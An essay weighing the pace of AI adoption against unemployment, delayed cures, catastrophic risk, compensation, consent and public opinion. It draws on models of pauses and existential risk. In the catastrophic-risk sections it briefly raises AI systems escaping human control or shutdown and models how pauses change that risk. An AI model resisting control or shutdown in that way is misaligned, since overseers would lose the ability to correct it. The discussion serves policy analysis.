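Suppose a year is worth 1 unit now and 5 at the end of history. Moving history forward by a year gains 4 units if the end date is fixed, but loses 1 if the end also comes a year sooner. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), also by Ord, compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

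Historians can show that past progress made life better, but they cannot tell from that evidence which case applies. Ord does not claim that progress is bad, and he points out that bringing it forward could still help if doing so skipped a year of danger, or if some kinds of progress, such as better institutions, moved ahead of others.

The same reasoning applies to a shorter disruption. Cutting out a year of disruption is a gain if humanity's end date is fixed and later years are better. If the end date moves earlier too, it is a gain only if the lost year would have been worse than no year at all. However, Ord's sums do not consider who benefits, and an 80-year-old woman with cancer gains from an earlier cure whether or not humanity's end date moves.

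### Whether the relief would arrive

All these arguments for speed depend on the benefits reaching people who are suffering now. Barnett gives a reason to expect some delay. He argues that better medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in every hospital, because the machines also required other industries, such as large plants for making liquid helium. He concludes that AI has to speed up the whole economy, not just medical research. This is the best argument that everyday adoption would help relieve disease, but it also means that many jobs could disappear years before the cures arrive.

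If the lag before a cure stays the same length, starting five years earlier brings the cure five years earlier. A lag therefore defeats the case for speed only if something else determines when the cure arrives. Nearly 5 million children under five die each year, many from pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria, which already have cheap treatments. Their families need clinics, nurses, clean water and money, and faster AI adoption in American offices would provide these only if somebody spent the proceeds on them.

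New technology has often reached poor people late. Effective combinations of HIV drugs were available in rich countries from 1996, at more than $10,000 a year per patient. By the end of 2002, only about 1% of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them were getting them. Access grew quickly after generic manufacturers cut the price and foreign governments paid for treatment. By the end of 2021, a year after Britain gave its first covid vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Driverless taxis may also reach poor people late, since Waymo operates in American cities and about nine in ten road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries.

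Growth could still do more for poor people than aid does. China's long boom lifted hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty, but it relied heavily on factories where low-paid workers made goods for richer countries. If robots in those richer countries can do that work more cheaply, faster adoption there could keep countries that are still poor from growing the same way.

The case for speed is much stronger for particular treatments. European regulators gave a favourable opinion on the first malaria vaccine in 2015, but the World Health Organization did not recommend it for wide use until 2021, after pilot programmes. Malaria killed roughly 600,000 people a year in that period, most of them young African children. The vaccine was only partly effective, and the pilots answered real questions about its safety. Even so, a faster programme would probably have saved many lives without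 putting anyone out of work.

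## Catastrophic and irreversible harm

The simple model of total suffering counts harm only during the transition, so it leaves out harms that never end. Human extinction is the clearest example. Others are a dictatorship that stays in power forever by using AI to watch everyone, and AI systems that people can no longer control or shut down. Because these harms are permanent, faster adoption can change only how likely they are, not how long they last.

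Small changes in that likelihood matter a great deal. In the earlier example, a ten-year transition caused 18 units of harm a year, or 180 in total. If a faster transition added one percentage point to the chance that harm would continue at that rate for 1,000 years, the expected extra harm would be 1% of 18,000 units, which is also 180. If the harm went on forever, the sum would be infinite, and any chance of it would outweigh every ordinary harm. But going fast and going slowly both carry some chance of a permanent loss, so this doesn't help in choosing a pace. It makes more sense to compare how likely such a loss is at each pace and favor the one where it is least likely.

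### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of risk that speed affects differently. State risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which becomes more likely the longer people go without a way to deflect asteroids. Transition risk, which Bostrom called step risk, comes from the change itself and depends on how well people have prepared for it. Hurrying reduces state risk, but it can increase transition risk by leaving less time to prepare.

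Advanced AI could involve both. Suppose there is a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and that advanced AI would end this risk when it arrived. Suppose also that the arrival itself has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that preparation lowers this chance. Waiting a year then improves the odds of survival if:

`0.995 × (1 − arrival risk next year) > 1 − arrival risk now`

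The right-hand side is 0.9, so the arrival risk next year has to be below 9.55%. A year's delay is worthwhile only if preparation removes at least 0.45 percentage points of risk, or about 4.5% of the original 10%. The best delay depends on how quickly the risk keeps falling:

| Share of arrival risk removed each year | Best delay | Arrival risk by then | Total risk, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
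| 3% | None | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 years | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 7 years | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| 20% | 7 years | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 4 years | 0.6% | 2.6% |

The size of the yearly risk matters just as much. If it were 2%, preparation would have to remove 1.8 percentage points of risk in the first year to justify waiting, compared with 0.09 points if it were 0.1%. Natural disasters alone would hardly ever justify hurrying, since one estimate puts the natural risk of human extinction below one in 870,000 a year. The case for speed therefore depends on human-made dangers, and on advanced AI ending them.

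Nobody has measured how quickly preparation lowers the risk from AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a rough guess that safety research removes about one percentage point a year from a starting risk of 50%, and so would take about 50 years to eliminate it. With a starting risk that high, a year's delay needs to remove only 0.25 points to be worthwhile, so waiting would make sense. But if the risk started at 10% and also took 50 years to eliminate, each year would remove only 0.2 points, and waiting would not be worthwhile. People who agree about how long the safety problem will take to solve can therefore still disagree about delay if they disagree about how dangerous AI is now.

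*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies both kinds of risk to a period in which AI does more and more AI research. It starts from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that 18 months of development at full speed would carry a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start cuts this chance to 15% if developers move their research computing power from making AI more capable to making it safer.

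That large benefit depends on an assumption about how productive safety research is, which Gan also fitted to the group's opinions. If the research achieves nothing, stretching the 18 months to 30 would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people would only spend more months alongside dangerous AI. A pause in the last few weeks of the 18 months would also raise the risk, because the AI in use would already be dangerous and little development would be left to benefit from new safety knowledge. Bostrom prefers a late pause, but in Gan's model waiting is clearly better only if stronger AI makes safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. Even then, the best time to start the pause is around the ninth month.

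### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speed can lower the risk of a permanent catastrophe. In their first model, the yearly risk depends on the level of technology, and people have to pass through each level to reach the next, so faster progress means less time at the dangerous levels. A period with a 0.5% yearly risk carries an 18% total risk if it lasts 40 years, and 9.5% if it lasts 20. Stopping at a dangerous level would be the worst choice, because the risk would then continue until a catastrophe happened.

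If technology eventually becomes safe, faster progress gets people to safety sooner. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster cannot make one more likely. It could still make the catastrophe happen earlier, and some people would lose years of life as a result.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect safety in the end. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose from a disaster, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Risk therefore rises with technology at first and then falls. Some economists have described a similar pattern in pollution. In this model, long-term survival has a chance above zero only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as incomes rise and safety measures can keep up with new dangers.

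Speed has a small benefit in this illustration. If the yearly risk is 0.1% today, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument depends on several assumptions that may not hold for AI, including that safety technology speeds up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while protective measures follow a fixed schedule, and the chance of survival drops to zero. Faster progress in AI alone could be closer to that example than to their main model.

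They also assume that governments respond well to danger. They warn that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since one of the main ways growth helps in the model is by bringing strict regulation sooner. Deregulation would therefore remove part of what makes faster growth safe in the model. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier version of the paper, includes the objection that fear of conquest can lead countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are.

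Transition risk weakens the result further. Without any policy response, the total risk from developing a given set of technologies varies with speed like this:

`total transition risk is proportional to speed^(z − 1)`

Here z measures how steeply the yearly risk rises with the pace of development. If z is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, because the same experiments carry the same danger whenever they happen. If z is 1.5, doubling the pace multiplies the total risk by about 1.4. The formula has the same form as the one for job losses, and the case for speed is again weaker if harm is convex. Harm from AI may well be convex, because developers who work faster have less time to learn from one system before building the next. On the other hand, some protections cover many dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases guards against every risky biological experiment under way,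 whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, treats this as a general case against slowing down. But a passage it quotes from the paper allows for a limit beyond which faster growth adds more transition risk than the state risk it removes. The fastest possible growth is therefore not necessarily the safest, even if stagnation is dangerous.

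### How much danger growth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks when people should stop using an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In one simple example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, the best plan is to use the AI for 40 years. Over that time, incomes rise about 55-fold, and there is a one in three chance that everyone dies.

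If the value of extra income falls somewhat faster, the best plan is to stop after about four and a half years. By then, incomes are 57% higher and the cumulative risk of extinction is about 4%. Economists routinely assume either this faster decline or the slower one, so the model can't settle when to stop unless we already know how much rich people gain from getting richer. Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also helps them live longer, because they could then gain years of life as well as money.

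Jones's model addresses when to stop, not how fast to go. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if each step of progress carries a fixed risk, taking the steps faster doesn't change the total risk. A country could therefore accept Jones's reasons for using AI without accepting that it should hurry.

The danger could also come before most of the benefit. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain whose weak links are the tasks AI cannot yet do. Output cannot grow much faster until AI has taken over most of these tasks, but an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system and do great damage long before AI makes most people rich.

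### Learning before adopting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast to adopt a technology when nobody knows whether it will be harmful. In the paper's model, industries can switch one at a time to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may cause a disaster, such as crippling cyberattacks or mass unemployment. If it does, some of the industries that have switched will be unable to switch back.

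Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the paper's example, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20%, and if it is harmful, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The industries where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. If every industry switched at the start and a disaster came, half of them would be unable to stop using the technology.

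In the model, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. Adoption should take longer in the second case for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when a technology improves quickly, most of its benefits lie in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. The model's equations imply that the faster-improving technology should start to spread sooner, in about year 9 instead of year 18, but take longer to reach the industries where it could do the most harm.

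Faster improvement calls for slower adoption only in industries where the yearly damage from a disaster would exceed everything the technology produces there, and would grow with the technology's abilities. Where the damage would be smaller, faster improvement calls for faster adoption, although the best path is still gradual. An AI that controls a power grid might meet both conditions, but one that drafts letters for an estate agent probably would not.

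The 40- and 60-year figures are not realistic schedules for AI. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little to gain from switching early. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, some early adoption is worthwhile as an experiment, preferably where it is easy to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

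Firms in the model adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since a use of AI that badly harms democracy can be very profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries for a time and letting the rest choose freely. That would sacrifice much less than slowing adoption everywhere.

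### Slow institutions and hasty choices

Learning about a danger helps only if someone can act on it in time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose AI before the Act became law in 2024. Amodei worries that early government action on AI is at least a year behind the technology.

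Many people who build AI share this concern. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of development. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories said the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control that pace deliberately.

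An advocate of speed can reply that governments often act only once a problem is obvious, so slowing AI might just delay the laws too. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early, when they know little, but may lose their chance if they wait. It recommends that they start building the capacity to govern AI now, which would be useful at any pace. Delay would give them more time to do this, but would not ensure that they hired inspectors or wrote laws.

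Early choices can also be hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to give up AI even after finding that it harms learning. A hospital that has dismissed its records staff and forgotten its paper procedures cannot easily return to paper if its AI system fails. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises a much larger version of the problem. If people fix the values of a very powerful AI before they understand how economic growth adds to the risk of extinction, the AI may never take the measures needed to reduce that risk.

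A firm can often keep the ability to reverse its adoption of AI. It can retain a few people who know how to do the work by hand, for instance, or sign a short contract with its AI supplier. These precautions cost some money but need not take much time. However, firms in a hurry tend to see spare staff as a cost to cut.

Haste may do the most damage to testing, because a company that spends another month testing a model gives its rivals a month to win its customers. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind several state AI safety laws called on the leading companies to work together to pace development, because they feared that the rush could end in catastrophe. Bostrom notes that a safety test is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to delay a launch when the system fails it.

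However, speed and safety do not always conflict. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each competing firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can make it either more or less dangerous. A richer firm may be able to afford both faster development and better safety work, and whether it does both depends on the competition it faces.

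If AI finds software flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, a backlog of unfixed flaws builds up, much like the queue of workers waiting for retraining.

If attackers exploited a constant share of the flaws on record, doubling the number on record would double the number they exploited. That would not simply mean AI had made people less safe, because the flaws would have been there anyway and attackers might have found them first.

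### How delay can backfire

If a government pauses the development of new AI models while chips and methods keep improving, developers may make a large, sudden advance when the pause ends. Bostrom warns that this could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first. If available computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it is four times as large after a one-year pause and 64 times as large after three years.

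A well-designed pause could avoid much of that jump. Gan shows that after a year's wait, developers could repeat the original pace of progress using an eighth of their computing power for research instead of half, leaving the rest for safety work or customers. The rules would therefore have to limit how quickly development resumed after the pause. That is harder to enforce than a complete stop, because inspectors have to check what developers are using their computers for, not just whether a large training run is under way.

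A pause by one country can also let a less careful one take the lead. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The leader might therefore be able to spend a year on careful work without falling behind, but probably not five. Semafor reports that the group proposes a joint pause by the United States and China. An agreement would remove the need to race, provided each country could verify that the other was complying.

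Finally, delay can postpone defences. Existing AI already endangers people, and Bostrom points out that a pause prolongs this danger if more advanced AI would have reduced it. Better AI might, for example, repair software flaws as quickly as it finds them. Governments could try to advance defences without also advancing dangerous technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. This works less well when the defensive and dangerous technologies are nearly the same, since an AI that finds software flaws to repair them could also be used to find flaws to attack.

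All three replies are mainly about slowing AI development, and they give little reason to hurry the adoption of AI in ordinary offices. If a country's insurance companies replace their clerks over ten years instead of three, the country can still build the most advanced models and use them to defend its networks, although its AI companies would earn less at home to pay for the next models.

### Suffering after the transition

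Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. On these views, the end state would be better than the present only if it contained less suffering, or at least less of the worst kinds, however rich or numerous people became. A long future could easily matter more than the transition before it.

Suppose the world now contains 100 units of suffering a year, and that the transition leads to either a good future with 10 units a year or a bad one with 1,000, each lasting 1,000 years. Reaching the good future five years earlier prevents 450 units. Each percentage point added to the chance of the bad future adds 9,900 units of expected suffering. Faster adoption is therefore worse if it raises that chance by more than about 0.05 percentage points.

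*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, discusses futures with vastly more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. Such futures need not involve extinction. One possibility is that people or AI systems create enormous numbers of digital minds that can suffer, and run them without regard for their welfare. Another is that a cruel government uses AI to stay in power permanently. People might also use cheap robots to expand factory farming, which already kills more than 80 billion land animals a year.

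The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that if reducing suffering were all that mattered, a painless end to all life would seem desirable. Many people who give suffering priority reject that conclusion because they also value other things, such as consent and the lives people want to continue. But even someone who accepted it would have little reason to welcome an AI catastrophe, because the surviving AI systems might create new suffering.

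Suffering-focused views can favour speed, since people and animals already in extreme pain would gain from earlier relief. Quicker success by a careful group of AI developers could also prevent a conflict that a long race between rivals might cause. A faster transition might bring cheap cultivated meat sooner, which could end factory farming. But nobody has shown that faster adoption is more likely to end factory farming than to make it cheaper, and on a suffering-focused view, which of these happens could matter more than how long the disruption lasts.

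## Who bears the cost and who decides

A faster transition could cause less total suffering and still be the worse choice, because the total leaves out who suffers and whether they agreed to it. Suppose a fast path does 10 units of harm to each of 1 million people, mostly through long unemployment, while a slow path does 1 unit to each of 12 million people through lower pay and worry. The fast path then causes less total harm, at 10 million units compared with 12 million.

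### Large losses for a few, small losses for many

Giving extra weight to the worst off could change that, depending on how well off people are to begin with. If everyone starts equally well off, the people who lose 10 units on the fast path end up far below those who lose 1 on the slow path. The slow path then comes out better if each unit lost on the fast path counts just over 20% more than a unit lost on the slow path. In practice people start from different positions, and the same extra weight could favour the fast path if it mainly hit lawyers with savings while the slow path hit cleaners who could barely pay the rent.

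The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), denies that small burdens on many people can outweigh a large burden on one. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under fallen equipment in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. A rescue would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue the technician however many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable. Likewise, someone who loses 10 units on the fast path has a stronger complaint than anyone who loses 1 on the slow path. By this reasoning, the slow path is right even if a billion people each lose 1 unit on it.

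A strict version of this view gives odd results when the burdens are close. It would require sparing 1 million people a loss of 10 units each even if 12 million others then lost 9 each. Scanlon favors the larger group when individual burdens are equal, and thinks group size may also matter when the smaller burden is still serious compared with the larger one. That could easily apply to AI, since years of lower pay are much worse than missing part of a football match.

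The complaint is also weaker if nobody knows in advance who will lose. In a workforce of 100 million, the fast path would give each person a 1% chance of losing 10 units, an expected loss of 0.1. The slow path would give each a 12% chance of losing 1 unit, an expected loss of 0.12, so everyone would have some reason to choose the fast path. In practice, people know something about their own risk. If the million losers all came from 5 million office workers, each of those workers would face an expected loss of 2 units on the fast path and at most 1 on the slow path.

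Delay also harms people, some of them more than losing a job would. Suppose the slow path also delays a treatment for 100,000 seriously ill people, who lose 50 units each. The table squares each person's harm, which is one way to give extra weight to the worst off.

| | Fast path | Slow path | Slow path with late treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 10 million | 12 million | 17 million |
| Total with each person's harm squared | 100 million | 12 million | 262 million |
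| Largest loss to one person | 10 | 1 | 50 |

With the patients included, the fast path comes out better under all three methods. A government might be able to spare both groups by approving medical AI quickly while letting insurance offices change slowly. That would be harder if Barnett is right that medical progress depends on speeding up the whole economy.

### Compensation

Advocates of faster adoption can answer that a richer country could compensate the people who lose. Suppose faster adoption costs 1 million workers $60,000 each, or $60 billion, and brings 100 million other people a total of $100 billion. The winners could repay the losers in full and keep $40 billion. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could do this, whether or not they did.

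Their test is a reasonable way to check whether a change makes a country richer, but it does not justify the losses. If the winners do not compensate the losers, 1 million people are $60,000 poorer and everyone else is $1,000 richer. A payment that was possible but never made does not help a clerk who is behind on the rent. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that the test is unnecessary if the winners do pay, because everyone is then better off, and unconvincing if they do not.

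Hicks hoped that if a country kept making such changes, nearly everyone would benefit in the long run, because the losers from one change would gain from others. This is plausible for a series of small changes, but much less so for one large change that ends a 55-year-old's career.

Not every loss calls for compensation. A café owes nothing to the rival whose customers it attracts. But people have a better claim to payment when a government brings their losses forward, or makes them larger, so that others suffer less, as it would under the shorter-pain argument. That claim may be hard to enforce across borders. If American AI replaces call-centre staff in Manila, most of the profit may go to companies and customers that the Philippine government has little power to tax.

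Those who gain from AI may also find it easy to break a promise to compensate others later, because people without work have less bargaining power. Sterri, in *AI and the Transition Paradox*, adds that lower employment and wages would cut tax revenue just when people needed more support. Optimists such as the psychologist Steven Pinker expect governments to keep spending more on social programmes as countries get richer. Sterri replies that organised workers had to fight for most of those programmes. The office workers most exposed to AI are poorly placed to do the same, at least in the United States, where fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union and membership is lowest in the most exposed jobs. Compensation is therefore a much better reason to accept a fast transition if it becomes law before the losses happen.

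### Which policies would slow adoption

*Getting to all-of-the-above* (June 2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, sorts policies for workers into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Brakes limit the use of AI to replace people but don't discourage its use in general. In 2025, for example, Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. An Illinois therapist can still use AI for paperwork, so the ban slows displacement more than adoption. But it may hurt people who cannot find a human therapist.

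Steering policies influence what workers and employers choose. Training more nurses and electricians would not slow adoption. Some New York bills probably would, because they would tax companies that replace workers or withhold subsidies from those companies. In *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF opposes steering innovation away from displacement. Technology that replaces workers may well be good for labour as a whole, but that does not help the people it replaces unless somebody compensates them.

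Buffers reduce the harm to people who lose work. They include unemployment insurance, retraining, and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Shifts are larger changes, such as a shorter working week or a public fund that gives everyone a share of the wealth from AI. Neither would slow adoption much unless a government paid for it with a heavy tax on AI. Generous buffers could even speed up adoption, because workers who know they will have an income have less reason to resist it.

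In July 2026 a group of economists released a statement on AI and the economy. More than 200 people signed it at first, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026), and nearly 2,000 had signed two days later (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). The statement warns of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time (Fortune, 2026) and calls for new incentives, guardrails and institutions. But it contains no specific proposals for laws (Wilson, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*, 2026), so its signatories could disagree completely about whether to slow adoption.

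The most detailed plan is *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, a December 2026 report from a task force set up by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The task force is not a government body, though two US senators, a Republican and a Democrat, co-chair it with representatives of SCSP and NVIDIA. SCSP's *AI & the Future of Work* also lists a member from OpenAI. The report's 19 recommendations include changes to unemployment insurance, help designed for workers displaced by AI, paid entry-level posts and relocation support. It also recommends subsidised AI accounts for students and small businesses. These would speed up adoption, which would benefit NVIDIA because it sells the chips that AI runs on.

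| Proposal | Likely effect on adoption | Help for displaced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow it where AI would replace people | Some keep their jobs for longer |
| Steers | Slow it only if they tax or penalise replacement | Better chances of finding safer work |
| Buffers | Little, or slightly faster | Income and retraining |
| Shifts | Little, depending on who pays | Shared work or a separate income |
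| *We Must Act Now* | None directly | None until governments act |
| SCSP–NVIDIA task force | Faster | Income, training and relocation, if funded |

### Whether support could arrive in time

The task force wants governments and others to design or implement its recommendations within 12 to 24 months. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) notes that none has been enacted, that no government funding is confirmed, and that the proposed AI Prosperity Fund has no set amount. Even if Congress acted at once, much of the help could start just as displacement peaked on the fast path in Levy Yeyati's model.

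The pandemic showed how hard it is to repair an unemployment benefits system during an emergency. In 2020 new American claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million. The previous record, set in 1982, was 695,000. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from the workers' rights group NELP, says it was by then too late for the sweeping reforms that earlier commissions had recommended. Congress instead added three new programmes because the existing system covered too few people, paid too little and stopped too soon. It made the $600 weekly supplement a flat sum partly because old state computers could not easily calculate a share of each person's wages. As a result, many recipients got more than they had earned at work.

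Governments can get money to people quickly, if clumsily. Retraining is much harder to expand quickly, although more training places would make a faster transition less harmful. Brookings says the United States spends little on training compared with other advanced economies, gets a poor return and is slow to reform. A bipartisan group described in Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* intends to spend a year just writing policy plans for several possible futures.

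The task force also proposes triggers, which would start or expand support automatically when labour-market figures crossed a threshold that legislators had set before an emergency. An existing American programme, Extended Benefits, works this way. It adds weeks of unemployment pay in states with high unemployment, but its basic trigger also requires the rate to be at least 20% above its level in the previous two years. Payments can therefore stop while unemployment is still high, because it is no longer rising. This could easily happen in a long AI transition. A national trigger could also miss a town where most of the office jobs disappear, and an unemployment trigger would miss people who stop looking for work.

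Brookings attributes the mildness of the disruption so far mainly to organisational friction rather than to labour laws or workers' bargaining power. This friction gives governments some time to prepare, but nobody planned it, and it could end quickly if AI agents become easier to install. With American unemployment at 4.0%, there is still time to build better support, but faster adoption would shorten it.

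### Consent

Compensation cannot make up for a catastrophe that kills the people who would receive it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. For a passenger with 40 years left, that risk is an expected loss of almost five months, so the family would obviously refuse. They can refuse because the driver asks first, but people exposed to catastrophic AI risk may not be given that choice.

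In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He does not require everyone's consent, because that would amount to a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed a similar public statement from late 2025, which called for prohibiting superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it is safe.

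The main reply is that nobody consented to the status quo either, including the ageing and disease that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would end. One passenger in the taxi might be having a heart attack on the way to hospital. Saving five minutes could then be worth a 1% risk, and that passenger could die if the others refuse.

This changes what the passengers might reasonably answer, but the driver should still ask them. It also shows that supporters of a ban need to justify it to the people who would die waiting. The disagreement is about what should happen until people around the world have answered. Häggström would wait, with good reason, because people can end a delay later but cannot undo extinction. But a delay would also do permanent harm to the patients who die during it.

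Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that we put other people at risk every day without asking, for example by driving to work. Requiring consent for every small risk would make ordinary life impossible. But an American's chance of dying on the roads is roughly 1 in 8,500 a year, and a 1% risk is about 85 times larger. Drivers also accept similar risks from each other, under speed limits and licensing rules set by elected governments.

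A majority vote is imperfect consent, because if 60% of people agreed to the risk, the other 40% would still bear it. Nobody has a practical way to ask the whole world, and people could hardly give informed consent while experts disagree so widely about the danger. Häggström's requirement might therefore delay superintelligence for decades, which makes it closer to a ban than it sounds, though his supporters could accept that.

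These concerns are weaker when the change is replacing invoice clerks, which does not put everyone's life at risk. Democracies usually settle such questions through elections and ordinary laws, and a legislature can legitimately choose a faster transition even if many people dislike it. It matters more who sets the rules for the most powerful systems. In October 2026 the White House launched a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force will carry out an accord with six leading developers, and that the industry may be allowed to create its own body for safety and security standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) argues that self-regulation can be effective, but that public trust also requires the involvement of government and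 others. Rules that companies write for themselves are weak evidence of public consent.

### What people think about the pace

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast. The table combines results from Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), YouGov (2026), and an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). It also includes a 2026 poll of registered voters cited by The Irish Times.

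| Poll | Question | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | Pace at which AI is advancing | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | Pace at which AI is advancing | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | Pace at which AI is developing in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Registered voters, 2026 | Pace at which the use of AI is moving | 60% | 30% | 6% |

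In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers. Only about half want it to give high priority to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

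Only the poll of registered voters was about the use of AI, which is closer to adoption. The other three were about how fast AI is advancing or developing, and people may have been thinking of new models, lost jobs or both. People can want AI to slow down and still use it, as many of them do. EconoTimes reports an August 2026 estimate that 40.5% of American workers used generative AI.

Survey answers can change a lot when a question mentions the downsides of going slowly. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reports a British survey in which 43% wanted to move responsibly at the expense of speed, and 39% wanted to move fast to stay at the frontier. The survey is old and from another country, so the comparison is rough. But a question that mentions no trade-off probably overstates how many people would accept the downsides of slowing down.

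None of these polls asked people to choose between a short, severe disruption and a long, mild one, so they cannot show that the public rejects the argument for a shorter disruption, which most people have probably never heard. They do show that a politician who speeds up AI cannot claim to be meeting popular demand. They are also good evidence of which risks people are willing to take, though a poor guide to how large those risks are.

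American opinion is also not enough to establish what the world would accept. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that majorities in most countries think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that optimism is highest in Southeast Asia. The kind of vote Häggström wants might therefore favor AI more than a vote in the United States would. But liking AI products doesn't mean agreeing to a risk of extinction.

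### Backlash

Pressing ahead against public opinion could also make the transition longer. The Irish Times column compares the public to passengers in a speeding car with no seat belt and no control of the wheel, and says nobody should be surprised if they vote to hit the brakes. After strong public opposition, the European Union similarly approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow very few.

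However, a backlash would have to be likely or long-lasting to outweigh the time saved. Suppose a fast transition takes four years and a slow one takes ten, and that a backlash would halt the fast one for eight years. The fast transition would take longer on average only if the chance of a backlash were above 75%. If the halt lasted 12 years, the chance would have to be above 50%. The harm could exceed the benefit at much lower probabilities, because people who had already lost their jobs would spend the halt waiting for the gains.

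Pressing ahead sometimes works, as it did when Uber started in many cities without clear legal permission and its customers then helped persuade governments to allow it. But Uber's customers could see how they benefited, while the people who lose most from AI at work may notice very little benefit. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports a poll in which 39% of British adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and only 20% saw it as an opportunity. The institute wants faster adoption and thinks the government has to build public trust to get it.

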